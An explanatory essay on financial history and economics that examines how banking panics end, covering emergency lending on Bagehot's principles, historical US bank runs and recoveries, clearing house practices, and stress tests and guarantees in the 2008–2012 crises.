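Lending freely matters because a refusal frightens people. Bagehot thought that if the Bank of England turned away one merchant with good security, everyone in the money market would know within half an hour. A lender that starts generously and then stops has spent its reserve without calming anyone.

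Good collateral protects the lender from loss. Bagehot saw no need to lend on bad security, because he believed that unsound firms were a small minority whose failure would not make the panic worse. But he wanted the Bank to accept whatever counted as good security in ordinary times. If a lender valued the illustrative bank's loans at panic prices, it would advance only 67.5 against them, no more than the bank would raise if it were forced to close.

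The high rate discourages people from borrowing just to be safe, which keeps the reserve for those who need it. Bagehot called it a fine on "unreasonable timidity" and wanted the Bank to impose it early. A high rate can also draw other lenders back into the market by making idle cash more costly to hold. A solvent bank can afford the rate for a short time. If the illustrative bank borrows 80 for a month at 10 per cent a year, it pays about 0.7, whereas a forced closure would destroy 22.5. Thornton could hardly have made a high rate a condition, because usury laws capped interest at 5 per cent.

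Lending can stop a panic even without a high interest rate. According to Tacitus, the emperor Tiberius ended a Roman banking crisis in AD 33 with interest-free three-year loans.

Later writers have reduced Bagehot's advice to a slogan about lending freely to solvent firms. Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, warns that the slogan can mislead anyone who ignores the British banking system it came from. The Bank of England made its emergency loans mostly to merchants and to brokers who dealt in bills (short-term promises to pay), and Bagehot's practical test for lending was the quality of the security they offered.

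### The panic of 1866

Bagehot's main example began on 10 May 1866, when Overend, Gurney and Company, a large dealer in bills, stopped paying its creditors. Bagehot called it the most trusted private firm in England. The Bank of England did not rescue the firm but lent heavily to others. The Bank had £5.8 million in its banking reserve just before the failure and advanced £13 million in the next few days. It could lend more than it held because much of the money stayed on deposit there. Over three months it lent £45 million, charging 10 per cent interest for much of that time.

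Only the Bank of England was making new loans. At the worst of the crisis, Bagehot wrote, a borrower could not raise even £50,000 elsewhere on British government bonds. He also argued that refusing to lend would not have protected the Bank, because other banks kept their reserves there and would have withdrawn them rather than fail while it survived.

Lending nearly exhausted the Bank's reserve, and the government had to help. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank to hold gold against all its notes beyond a fixed amount. The day after Overend failed, the government gave the Bank permission to issue notes beyond that limit without gold, as it had in 1847 and 1857. This makes it hard to tell whether the calm came more from the loans or from knowing that the Bank would not run out of notes. In 1847 the permission was enough to calm the panic without the Bank having to use it.

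The panic of 1825 is a clearer comparison because the Bank of England tried both policies. It first protected its small reserve by lending as little as possible, and credit almost disappeared. It then lent on nearly every kind of security it could accept, and the panic subsided within a day or two. The panic might have been close to ending anyway, so this evidence is only suggestive. Comparing similar banks with and without access to emergency loans, as in Mississippi and Florida around 1930, is a better test.

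### What last-resort lending requires

A central bank can follow Bagehot's rules only if certain legal and institutional preconditions are met. Calomiris, Flandreau and Laeven (2016) identify five in *Political Foundations of the Lender of Last Resort*, all of which required political agreement.

| Precondition | Why the lender needs it | How Britain met it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to create money that people will accept | Its existing cash could run out | An 1833 law made Bank of England notes legal tender, and the government could relax the 1844 limit |
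| A mandate to act in a crisis | A private bank may prefer to protect itself | Parliament could revoke the Bank's charter, and government letters signalled when to act |
| Freedom to raise interest rates | A legal cap rules out a high rate | The 1833 law lifted the cap for bills of up to three months |
| A tax on crisis profits | Shareholders could exploit the Bank's monopoly | Parliament taxed the profits from notes issued above the limit |
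| Lending standards set in advance | The lender could favour friends or punish rivals | The Bank kept a rating book with a limit for each borrower |

Legal tender status matters because an ordinary bank can't keep lending through a panic by issuing its own notes. As it issues more, its risk of default rises, and people eventually refuse the notes. Creditors have to accept legal tender in payment of debts, so they remain willing to hold it.

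The other preconditions involve compromises. If the tax on crisis profits is too high, a privately owned lender has little reason to take risks. The rating book limited ad hoc favouritism, but the ratings could be biased. Some contemporaries suspected that the Bank let Overend fail because the firm was a rival, while others thought it was simply insolvent. The mandate also remained in dispute. Even after 1866, Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank, denied that it had a duty to keep money ready for other banks.

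Political obstacles help explain why countries that suffered panics didn't always create a lender of last resort. The United States had repeated banking crises in the nineteenth century but did not found the Federal Reserve until 1913. Canada had no central bank until 1935, yet avoided severe banking crises. Its few large banks had branches across the country and could watch one another and act together. When two banks failed in 1906 and 1908, the Bank of Montreal organised takeovers, and the surviving banks shared the losses. The thousands of small, single-office banks in the United States could not have done this nationally.

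Economists also disagree about whether a central bank has to lend to particular borrowers. Lacker argues that it could supply the same amount of cash by buying government bonds, without choosing among borrowers. Calomiris and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because it does little to reduce the risk that a troubled bank will default. For the illustrative bank, bond purchases help only if somebody lends it the new cash. That may happen in a mild panic, but Bagehot's account of 1866 suggests the bank can't rely on this in a severe one.

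### Moral hazard and stigma

Hankey thought *The Economist* was encouraging moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the cost. He called it a "most mischievous doctrine" that the Bank of England should keep money available for bankers who had tied up their own. Bagehot replied that no other large store of unused cash existed, so the Bank had to provide the money. That was a good answer to what to do in the next panic, but it did not show that bankers would remain careful.

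The high rate does little to keep banks careful. Suppose a bank can keep an extra 20 in cash or lend it out at 5 per cent and earn 1 a year. A panic comes once in 20 years, and the bank then has to borrow 20 for a month at 10 per cent. The loan costs it about 0.17, but it has earned 20 over those 20 years. Unless a rule requires banks to hold more cash, or they doubt that they will be able to borrow, they have good reason to hold less.

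Diamond and Dybvig add that rescuing banks only when many fail together doesn't solve the problem. Banks may then all take the same risk, such as a bet on interest rates, because they expect the lender to save them as a group.

A lender can try to limit moral hazard by letting some firms fail. The Bank of England helped Overend in 1857, restricted bill brokers' access to its loans the following year and refused to save Overend in 1866. Calomiris and colleagues find that most central banks before the Second World War tried to protect the financial system rather than individual banks. They blame the more frequent and severe crises since 1970 on generous deposit insurance and government bailouts. This criticism applies less to secured loans at high interest rates, which leave a bank's losses with its owners.

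The opposite problem is that banks may avoid emergency loans because borrowing makes them look weak, which is known as stigma. In September 2007, customers of the British mortgage lender Northern Rock queued to withdraw their money after news broke that it needed support from the Bank of England. They kept withdrawing it until the government promised to guarantee their deposits. A high interest rate on emergency loans can make stigma worse, because a bank that pays it has probably failed to borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

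Official policy encouraged some of this reluctance. Lacker notes that the Federal Reserve changed its rules in 1955 to make banks less willing to borrow from it, and stopped discouraging them only in 2003. In December 2007 it began auctioning loans to many banks at once, so that no single borrower would stand out. Stigma is probably weaker once a panic is widespread, as in 1866, because sound firms are borrowing too. It is more of an obstacle at the start, when lending could do the most good.

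### Telling illiquid banks from insolvent ones

Bagehot's rules work best if the lender can tell good security from bad. The illustrative bank is insolvent if its loans will return 0.88, but only short of cash if they will return 0.90. Nobody can value loans that precisely even in a calm week, and in a panic there may be no buyers to set a price. Prices from ordinary times are a sensible guide if the fall in prices is temporary, but too high if borrowers have become less able to repay.

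In this example, wrongly refusing to lend costs about six times as much as wrongly lending. Suppose the lender believes that the loans will return 0.95, and they return only 0.85. It advances the 80 that the bank needs, gets back 76.5 and loses 3.5. If it instead refuses to lend to a solvent bank with loans worth 85.5, the bank has to close, which destroys about 21 of that value. The advantage of lending shrinks if the insolvent bank's losses are much larger, or if it uses the extra time to gamble with its remaining assets.

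The absence of a run doesn't prove that a bank is sound, either. Correia and colleagues point out that some depositors are "sleepy" and never withdraw. If depositors holding 80 of the illustrative bank's 90 in deposits are sleepy, its cash covers everyone else. The bank can then stay open with loans that will return only 0.80, until the loans fall due and it fails.

What emergency lending can achieve therefore depends on how many of the banks that run short of cash are still solvent. Correia and colleagues conclude from American records that most banks that failed after runs were probably already insolvent. If so, cash alone could not have saved them.

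## The view that panics end only when losses are dealt with

A central bank can replace the money that depositors withdraw, but it can't make borrowers repay bad loans. On this view, most banks that fail in a panic were insolvent before the run began, so emergency cash only delays their failure. The crisis ends when somebody admits the losses and bears them. Owners or the government can recapitalise a bank by putting in new money as capital instead of lending it, or the authorities can close it and leave its creditors with the loss.

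The illustrative bank from the last section holds 10 in cash and owes depositors 90, so if its loans will return only 72, it is 8 short. If a central bank lent it enough to pay off all its depositors, the central bank would bear that loss instead. New capital of 8 would make the bank just solvent, but not safe from a run. A forced closure would still cut the value of its loans to 54, so depositors would have reason to run unless the bank held at least 36 in cash, which would take 26 of new capital in total.

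Closing the bank also costs 26, because depositors get back only 64 of their 90. The bank had already lost 8 of the 26 before anyone asked for their money, and the closure destroys the other 18. Much of the argument about runs is over how large these two losses were in real failures.

### Finding runs in old newspapers

American officials kept careful records of bank failures but not of runs, so researchers could rarely compare runs that banks survived with runs they did not. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to identify 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934, when federal deposit insurance began.

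The researchers started with 372 million newspaper articles. A keyword search and a cheap language model reduced these to 801,000, and a more capable model then read cleaner copies of the text and extracted every bank, date and event. The troubles of New York's Knickerbocker Trust Company in 1907 appeared in more than 1,000 articles, so the researchers grouped reports about the same bank within a year into one episode. Three language models classified each episode, by majority vote if they disagreed, and the researchers then checked the results by hand.

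To test the result, eight students spent a month searching newspapers for runs themselves. The database contained 94 per cent of the runs they found on national banks, which are chartered by the federal government. It is less complete for other banks, and for small banks in general, because newspapers often ignored them.

Slightly more than half of the runs, 2,074, did not end in failure. The researchers also found 10,341 failures, and newspapers mentioned a run in fewer than a fifth of them. Deposit records suggest heavy withdrawals were more common. In figures Correia and colleagues collected for their review, 58 per cent of the national banks that failed between 1880 and 1934 had lost more than 7.5 per cent of their deposits since their last financial statement. Some of those banks lost deposits gradually over several months, so the share of failures with a run probably lies between the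 two figures.

### Which banks failed after a run

Correia and colleagues scored the financial health of national banks from accounts published before each run. Banks scored well if they had kept past profits and badly if they relied on expensive borrowing to supplement their deposits. A run raised the chance of failing that year by 59 percentage points in the weakest tenth of banks, but by only about 10 points in the strongest tenth.

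Weak banks were also more likely to suffer a run. Each year, about 110 in every 10,000 banks in the weakest tenth had a run, compared with fewer than 25 in the strongest. Together, these figures imply that about 65 in 10,000 of the weakest banks had a run and failed because of it or alongside it, compared with two or three of the strongest. Even the figure for the strongest banks may overstate how often runs destroyed healthy banks, because published accounts could hide fraud and recent losses.

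The high failure rate among weak banks is harder to interpret, because some of those that failed may have been solvent but had too little capital to survive a forced closure. The pattern therefore shows that runs did not regularly destroy plainly healthy banks, but they may still have destroyed many struggling banks that could have recovered.

About 30 per cent of runs that followed a run on another bank in the same city ended in the bank's failure, compared with 44 per cent of other runs. This suggests that frightened depositors were also running on sound banks. Runs were more likely to end in failure when local businesses were failing, since a bankrupt business can't repay its loans. Each extra percentage point in a state's business failure rate raised the chance that a run would end in the bank's failure by 7 percentage points.

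### Runs that began with a mistake

Some runs had nothing to do with losses. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at a bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other customers thought they were seeing a run. The First National Bank of Minneapolis suffered a run after newspapers reported that it had closed, confusing it with the First National Bank of Memphis.

Correia and colleagues found 53 runs on national banks that began with this kind of rumour or confusion. These runs most resemble those in Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which fear alone can destroy a sound bank. Only 11 per cent, or about six, ended in failure, and the estimated effect on banks in the strongest third was zero. One of the failures was in Clovis, New Mexico, in 1924. A false rumour started the run, but examiners then judged all the bank's assets doubtful, and depositors recovered only 29 per cent of their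 money.

The 11 per cent figure may be too low. It covers only runs that a newspaper said were based on wrong information. Reporters would have found that easier to say about a bank that survived, because a failure would have made the rumour look true. There are so few cases that a handful of missing failures would raise the figure considerably.

### How strong banks survived

Surviving banks were more likely than failed banks to have paid everyone who asked, borrowed from other banks, or reassured the crowd by having cash delivered in plain view. Newspapers reported owners and investors putting in money equally often at both groups of banks, which makes sense if many of those contributions were smaller than the losses.

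When withdrawals were too heavy, a bank could close temporarily. Among national banks, this happened in 28 per cent of the runs that did not end in failure. Examiners could then inspect the books and let the bank reopen if it was solvent. In about a tenth of all runs, newspapers reported that the local clearing house had helped by lending money or examining the bank.

An examination can replace a ruinous closure with a much smaller cost. A run could destroy the illustrative bank, although it was solvent, if its loans would return anywhere between 0.89 and 1.19 for each unit lent. Suppose the bank can instead suspend payments, prove that it is solvent and reopen, at a cost of 5 per cent of the value of its loans. The upper limit then falls to

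$$\frac{80}{0.95\times 90}\approx 0.94,$$

so a run can destroy the solvent bank only if its loans return between 0.89 and 0.94.

Even at surviving banks, deposits and loans each fell by an average of about 7 per cent of the bank's assets and stayed lower for more than four years. Most of this decline was at weak banks, and strong banks lost almost nothing. Correia and colleagues found a similar difference between cities. After a run on a weak bank, deposits and lending across the city fell by more than 20 per cent, but they did not fall significantly after a run on a strong one. This doesn't prove that the runs on weak banks caused these declines, because a local slump could have caused both the runs and the fall in lending.

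### What creditors got back

When a national bank failed, an official called a receiver collected what he could from its assets and paid its creditors. If the assets had been worth more than the debts just before the bank closed, creditors should have recovered most of their money. On average, receivers collected enough to repay only 75 per cent of the debts, according to Correia and colleagues, and 72 per cent at banks that had suffered heavy withdrawals. Creditors lost money in 81 per cent of failures. Unsecured depositors recovered less than creditors as a whole, about 66 cents on the dollar.

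A low recovery doesn't prove that a bank was insolvent before it closed, because closure itself may have destroyed a share ρ of the value of its assets. A solvent bank has assets worth at least as much as its debts, so after closure its creditors should recover at least

$$1-\rho$$

of what it owes them. If they recover 75 per cent, the bank could have been solvent only if closure destroyed at least a quarter of its assets' value. If closure destroyed a tenth, the assets had been worth only about 83 per cent of the debts beforehand.

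Receivers usually collected loans over several years and needed a court's permission to sell assets, which helped them avoid selling at panic prices. Assets that examiners rated as good when a bank closed eventually yielded 89 cents on the dollar. This suggests that closure cost roughly a tenth of the value of sound loans, though some of those loans may have gone bad later for other reasons. Examiners rated only 36 per cent of the average failed bank's assets as good.

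Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, used recoveries to estimate how often a run could have destroyed a solvent bank. If closure destroyed no value, a run could have done so in fewer than 8 per cent of failures before federal deposit insurance. If closure destroyed a fifth of a bank's value, which they consider extreme, the share rises to 22 per cent.

Both percentages are shares of all failures, including those without a run. If 58 per cent of failures followed heavy withdrawals, between about one in seven and nearly two in five of those banks could have been solvent. Most banks that failed after a run were probably insolvent on either assumption, but the exceptions are more common than the 8 per cent figure suggests.

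Bank examiners blamed runs even less often, naming a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. They usually pointed to losses, fraud or a poor local economy. But their reports cover few failures from the Great Depression, when runs may have done more harm.

### Crises without runs

Baron, Verner and Xiong found that credit and output suffered even after "quiet" banking crises, which had no runs. This is evidence that runs do not cause most of the damage in banking crises. They also found that bank shares had usually fallen substantially before a panic began, which suggests that investors had noticed the losses before depositors rushed to withdraw.

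A bank may have to cut its lending sharply even if it loses no deposits. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and its regulator requires capital worth at least a tenth of its assets. If it loses 4 on bad loans, its assets fall to 96 and its capital to 6, which can support assets of only 60. It must then shrink its assets by 36 unless someone provides 4 of new capital. An emergency loan doesn't help, because it adds equally to the bank's assets and debts and so leaves its capital unchanged.

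Later research by Baron and other economists, reviewed by Correia and colleagues, supports this explanation. Aggressive emergency lending typically raised the market value of bank shares only modestly and briefly. It did not replace the capital that banks had lost.

### New capital or closure

Modern rescues also suggest that cash is rarely enough for a bank in serious trouble. *Ad Hoc Emergency Liquidity Assistance in the 21st Century*, by Kelly, Arnold and colleagues, examines 22 cases in which authorities lent to an individual institution they considered too important to fail suddenly. Lending alone did not end the run in any of them, and the authorities always had to follow it with another measure, such as new capital, a guarantee, a merger or a restructuring of the firm's debts.

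In several cases, the authorities lent enough to cover every withdrawal possible in the near future, but customers kept leaving. Kelly and colleagues argue that customers doubted whether the firm had a future, even if it could pay them that week. A firm that is solvent on paper can still lose the staff, customers or licences it needs to stay in business. They therefore recommend using cash to buy time for a lasting solution, and imposing tough terms on the firm in that solution rather than in the emergency loan. A high interest rate on the loan can drain the firm's resources and speed up the run.

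These 22 firms are not typical of borrowers in a panic, because authorities arrange special loans only when ordinary central bank lending has not been enough. The cases show that cash rarely fixes a very weak institution, but they provide little evidence about lending to hundreds of sounder banks at once, as Bagehot recommended.

Closing a failing bank deals with its losses by settling who bears them. Before deposit insurance, a run often forced a bank to close. Insured depositors have little reason to run, and failing American banks now lose only about 2 per cent of their deposits just before they fail, down from about 14 per cent before insurance. Supervisors therefore have to decide when to close a bank, and if they wait, it may stay open for years while its losses grow.

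Strict supervision has drawbacks too. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, compared stricter and more lenient supervision during the 2008 financial crisis. Stricter supervisors made banks admit more of their losses and closed failing banks sooner, which reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund but could also reduce lending. It may be cheaper to act before losses occur, and Clifford (2025), in *Why Banks Fail*, suggests limiting the dividends weak banks pay shareholders.

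### How a panic can create losses

The main weakness of this view is that it treats insolvency as existing before a panic, when a panic can also cause it. Banks that sell assets in a hurry push down prices for other banks. Businesses that lose their credit may fail and leave their debts unpaid. Suppose the illustrative bank's loans would return 0.95 in a calm year but only 0.85 after other banks in town have closed and caused some of its borrowers to fail. The receiver would find the bank insolvent, although emergency loans to the other banks might have kept it solvent. Recovery figures can't show whether the panic caused the insolvency, because they measure what the assets were worth afterward.

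The evidence is much better for single banks than for the collapse of a whole system. In *Failing Banks*, forecasts based on individual banks' accounts explain about 40 per cent of the variation in the national failure rate. The rest could reflect bad economic news, bank failures causing other failures, or both. At the height of the Great Depression, more banks failed than their earlier accounts could explain, and the Federal Reserve's records suggest that a shortage of cash played a larger part than usual. Examiners also found very bad assets in those years, so panic alone did not cause the failures.

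A run also determines when a weak bank closes, and the timing can affect how much its creditors lose. An early closure can stop an insolvent bank from gambling with its remaining assets. But a bank that closes at the bottom of a slump, alongside many others, may have to be wound up when its borrowers are least able to repay. Cash can postpone the closure until someone arranges a merger or raises new capital, which can reduce the final loss even when the bank would have failed without further help.

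Strong banks might not always survive without a public lender. In the newspaper records, about 35 per cent of runs ended in the bank's failure between 1863 and 1913, compared with 60 per cent between 1914 and 1928, after the founding of the Federal Reserve. Correia and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The Federal Reserve may have prevented many runs on healthy banks, so that most of the remaining runs were on banks that could not be saved. Or banks may have stopped maintaining the private arrangements through which they had helped one another. If those arrangements had kept strong banks from failing, such banks could be in danger in a panic so widespread that no other bank will lend.

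## The view that panics end when doubt is removed

In a panic, depositors can't tell which banks are insolvent, so they withdraw their money from sound banks too. On this view, the panic ends when somebody shows depositors which banks are sound, or when they no longer need to know. Cash and new capital help mainly by changing what people believe.

Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, American banks had no central bank to help them calm depositors, so they relied on their clearing houses, the associations through which they settled cheques. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) follows the New York Clearing House through five panics between 1873 and 1907.

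### How many banks became one

Each morning, clerks from New York's banks met to exchange the cheques their customers had written, and each bank paid or collected the difference. A bank that failed before settling would leave the others with a loss, so the banks had reason to watch one another. The clearing house could examine any member and demand collateral. Every member also had to publish its main figures each week.

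During a panic, the clearing house stopped publishing figures for individual banks and released only the members' combined total. Otherwise depositors could have identified the weakest bank, run on it and moved on to the next weakest. The economist Charles Goodhart considers this one of the main lessons of *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018), Gorton and Tallman's later book on the same panics.

The clearing house also issued loan certificates. A bank that owed other members $75,000 could pledge securities worth $100,000, receive $75,000 in certificates and hand those over instead of cash. It paid about 6 per cent interest on the certificates and kept its cash for depositors. If the bank failed and its collateral fell short, the surviving members shared the loss in proportion to their capital. In the worst panics, the clearing house kept the borrowers' names secret. It suspended one bank, the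 Chemical National, for three months for refusing to accept the certificates.

These measures were enough in 1884 and 1890, but in 1873, 1893 and 1907 banks also suspended convertibility, meaning they stopped paying out cash for deposits. This was illegal, but nobody enforced the law. The clearing house never formally ordered suspension, but once one large bank suspended, the others stopped receiving cash from it and had to do the same.

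Meanwhile, the clearing house examined banks that were the subject of rumours and told the public only whether they had passed. In October 1907 it examined the Mercantile National Bank one evening, declared it solvent at midnight and let it open the next morning. Nine other banks promised the Mercantile $200,000 each, and the clearing house asked all of the Mercantile's directors to resign.

These verdicts were not always candid. In November 1881, a calmer time, the clearing house examined the Tradesmen's National Bank and announced that it was "entirely sound". Five days later, its committee recorded that it had warned the bank's officers that many of their assets were weak and that disaster would follow unless they changed their ways. The public statement ended the alarm, but it would have been much less effective if depositors had known about the private warning.

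### The price of cash

During a suspension, a depositor could still get a certified cheque, which other banks accepted but nobody could exchange for cash at a bank. People who needed cash bought it from brokers with these cheques. If $1.00 in cash cost $1.05 in certified cheques, the currency premium was 5 per cent. The premium peaked at roughly that level in all three suspensions.

Gorton and Tallman treat the premium as a measure of fear that the clearing house itself would fail. In a simplified version, suppose that people put the chance of failure at p and expect to lose a share ℓ of their money if it happens. If x is the premium, a cheque for $1 is worth 1/(1 + x) in cash, so

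$$p\,\ell=\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

At a premium of 5 per cent, the expected loss is about 4.8 cents on the dollar. That could mean a 24 per cent chance of losing a fifth of the money, or an 80 per cent chance of losing 6 per cent. Gorton and Tallman estimate that the clearing house had an 80 per cent chance of failing at the start of a suspension. Under this formula, that would mean people expected to lose very little if it failed.

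People could pay extra for cash because they needed it immediately, as well as out of fear. An employer with wages due on Friday might pay the premium even if it was certain that the cheques would be good in a month. A premium of zero therefore means that people no longer preferred cash to cheques, either because they trusted the banks again or because cash had become easier to get.

According to Gorton and Tallman, recovery followed a regular order. The premium fell to zero, the banks resumed payments, their combined reserves rose back above the required level, and finally the clearing house published figures for individual banks again.

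| Panic | Payments suspended | Premium reaches zero | Payments resume | Single banks' figures return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 22 September | 23 October | 1 November | 6 December |
| 1893 | 3 August | 2 September | 2 September | 4 November |
| 1907 | 26 October | 28 December | 1 January 1908 | 8 February 1908 |

The premium did not always disappear before payments resumed. In 1893 it disappeared on the day they resumed. Gorton and Tallman's own weekly figures show a small premium, between an eighth and three-eighths of a per cent, in the week payments resumed in 1908. The resumption dates are also approximate, because the banks did not announce that they had resumed payments.

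### Whether belief or gold came first

The premium attracted cash, which makes it hard to say what ended the panics of 1893 and 1907. Gold worth £1 was officially worth $4.87, but at a 4 per cent premium it bought $5.06 in certified cheques. Banks and gold dealers could therefore profit by borrowing in London, buying gold there and shipping it to New York. About $24 million in gold had arrived by 21 August 1893, and more than $100 million came in during the panic of 1907 and its aftermath.

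Across the three suspensions, a $10 million rise in New York banks' reserves during a week was associated with a fall of about 0.8 percentage points in the premium. Gorton and Tallman argue that the gold reassured depositors because it showed that foreigners trusted the banks. But the gold also gave the banks cash to pay out, and 22 weekly observations are too few to separate the two effects.

The panic of 1873 is better evidence that beliefs can change first. The United States was off the gold standard then, so the premium did not draw in gold in the same way. The New York Stock Exchange, which had closed for ten days, reopened on 30 September with no failures among its members. The premium fell from about 4 per cent on 1 October to about 1 per cent on 3 October, while the banks were still losing reserves, though more slowly. The banks had also agreed to pool their reserves, so depositors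 had a practical as well as a psychological reason to feel safer.

Reassurance failed when there was too little money behind it. In October 1907 an examiner reviewed the loans of the Trust Company of America, which did not belong to the clearing house. After hearing the results, J.P. Morgan's bank lent the company $1 million, but customers withdrew $13 million the next day.

A bank could pass its examination, receive generous support and still lose its depositors. In 1884 the clearing house declared the Metropolitan National Bank's capital intact and lent the bank about as much as it owed its depositors. Its deposits still fell from $7.4 million to $1.7 million in two weeks, and it closed for good in November. The support let customers leave without starting runs elsewhere, even though it did not persuade them to stay.

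Gorton and Tallman count only five members that failed during the five panics or soon afterwards, leaving out some ambiguous cases, and the clearing house lost nothing on its certificates. A Cato Institute review of their book objects that they do not clearly explain why they class some panics as severe and others as mild. This matters because the mild panics are their main examples of early action working. The review also argues that bankers who rescue one another with their own money have more reason to refuse a hopeless case than governments that use taxpayers' money.

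### When secrecy calms and when disclosure does

The clearing house could hide its members' weaknesses because they supported one another. Suppose ten banks each owe depositors 100. Nine have assets of 105 and one has assets of 70. Together they have 1,015 to pay 1,000, so if they guarantee one another's deposits, depositors don't need to know which bank is insolvent. If three banks have assets of 70, the total falls to 945. Depositors then have reason to run on every bank, including the seven that could have paid in full on their own.

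More generally, let b be the share of banks that are insolvent, k the shortfall at each of them, and e the surplus at each sound bank. Secrecy with joint liability can protect everyone only if

$$(1-b)\,e \ge b\,k.$$

If each sound bank has a surplus of 5 and each insolvent bank has a shortfall of 30, the surpluses can cover the shortfalls only if at most one bank in seven is insolvent. Beyond that point, publishing each bank's condition protects the sound banks by distinguishing them from the insolvent ones. But it also shows depositors which banks to run on, unless someone has already promised to cover the shortfalls.

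The real clearing house offered less than the one in this illustration. Members jointly backed the loan certificates but did not explicitly guarantee the certified cheques, let alone every deposit. Its methods therefore depended on people believing that the members would support one another.

American authorities used both approaches in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent to banks without naming the borrowers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares of 797 financial firms. In 2009 the authorities published estimates of what each of the largest banks could lose.

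### The 2009 stress tests

In February 2009 the US Treasury announced that supervisors would estimate how the 19 largest bank holding companies would fare if the recession turned out worse than expected. These firms held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*). More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists took part. Supervisors published each bank's results on 7 May. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital, and the government offered to supply it to any that couldn't raise it from investors.

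Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later called the stress tests one of the turning points of the crisis. In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), he explained that supervisors had broken with their usual confidentiality because investors craved credible information about losses. He was assessing his own institution's work, but share prices provide some independent support for his account.

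The New York Federal Reserve is part of the same system, but its economists used market data, comparing bank shares with their predicted movements around each announcement. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) reports that shares in the ten banks that needed capital had already fallen behind those in the other nine before the authorities announced the tests. Investors had largely worked out which banks were weak. When the results appeared, the weak banks' shares rose relative to the others', probably because their shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared. Among the weak banks, shares did worse where the shortfall was larger than expected. The peer-reviewed version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), also concludes that investors learned the size of the shortfalls rather than which banks had them.

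This shows that the tests reduced doubt, but not that they ended the panic. Morgan assumes that the panic was fundamentally about a lack of information. The weak banks' shares also rose in late February, when Bernanke said the government would not use the results to nationalise banks and the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital. Shareholders had reason to welcome both, whatever the tests found. The American stock market hit its low in early March, two months before the results came out. Not every later study found that the results moved bank shares.

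Publishing reassuring test results without a plan for the losses can fail, as it did in Europe. The EU's 2010 test found the banking system resilient, but Ireland needed a bailout about four months later. Dexia in Belgium and Bankia in Spain passed the 2011 test, then needed major restructuring within months.

*Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares these exercises with the American one. Shares in American financial firms fell by about 14 per cent in the months before the 2009 results and rose by 19 per cent in the months after. The comparison suggests that crisis tests are more convincing if the authorities publish results for each bank and have money available to cover the shortfalls. When Ireland tested its banks again in 2011, confidence recovered only about six months later, after the International Monetary Fund (IMF) confirmed that the authorities were using the results to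 recapitalise and restructure them. Irish financial shares then rose by almost 80 per cent, though they had lost 98 per cent of their value by the end of 2010.

Investors also learn less from disclosure when they are already well informed. Markets reacted more strongly to the 2009 stress test results than to those of any later American test through 2015, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

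### How a guarantee works

A guarantee makes a bank's condition irrelevant to its depositors, because a third party will pay them if the bank can't. If the example bank from the earlier sections is solvent, a credible guarantee removes the reason to run, and the guarantor pays nothing. If bad loans have left the bank 8 short, the guarantee still prevents the run, but the guarantor eventually pays the 8.

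The guarantor must be able to pay more than 8, however, because a forced closure would leave depositors 26 short. If the guarantor can pay 30, nobody needs to run. If it can pay only 15, it can cover the loss if depositors stay calm but not if they panic. Each depositor then has to guess what the others will do, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and a run would start from doubt about whether the guarantor can pay.

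In September 2008 the US government used a guarantee to stop a run on money market funds. These funds invest in short-term debt and aim to keep every share worth exactly $1, so many investors treat them like bank accounts. On 16 September one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents after losses on debt issued by the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within days. On 19 September the Treasury promised to cover the shortfall if shares in a participating fund fell below $1, for balances investors already held on that date.

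Withdrawals soon slowed sharply. The programme collected about $1.2 billion in fees and ended a year later without paying any claims. The funds held about $3.4 trillion, and the Treasury had set aside $50 billion to cover them. A loss of 3 cents on the dollar at every fund would have cost about twice what the Treasury had set aside, so investors must have thought either that fewer funds would lose money or that the government would find more.

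The guarantee gave investors a reason to stay and probably mattered a great deal, but the funds also received cash to pay those who left. On the same day as the guarantee, the Federal Reserve offered to lend banks the money to buy assets from the funds, and these loans reached about $150 billion within two weeks.

### Promises that central banks barely had to keep

Governments can suffer something like a run when investors stop lending to them. If a government has to replace €200 billion of debt and pays 7 per cent interest instead of 3, it owes an extra €8 billion a year. That makes default more likely, which gives investors a reason to demand even higher interest.

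Spain and Italy faced this problem in the summer of 2012. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. In September the ECB announced that it would buy the shorter-term bonds of countries that accepted a rescue programme, with no limit set in advance.

Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell by nearly half a percentage point on the day of Draghi's speech. It went from about 7.5 per cent shortly before the speech to about 5.3 per cent at the end of the year, and Italy's fell from about 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. The ECB has never bought a bond under this programme.

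Some of that decline may have had other causes, including European money for Spain's banks, but the immediate fall on the day of the speech is hard to explain without it. Under an earlier programme, the ECB had spent more than €200 billion on government bonds since 2010 while stressing that its purchases were limited, and borrowing costs had climbed again. The unlimited promise achieved more than these purchases, probably because investors knew the ECB could create the euros it needed. The last results of Spain's bank stress tests came out only weeks after the ECB had set out the terms of its pledge, so the calmer markets that followed can't be attributed to the tests alone.

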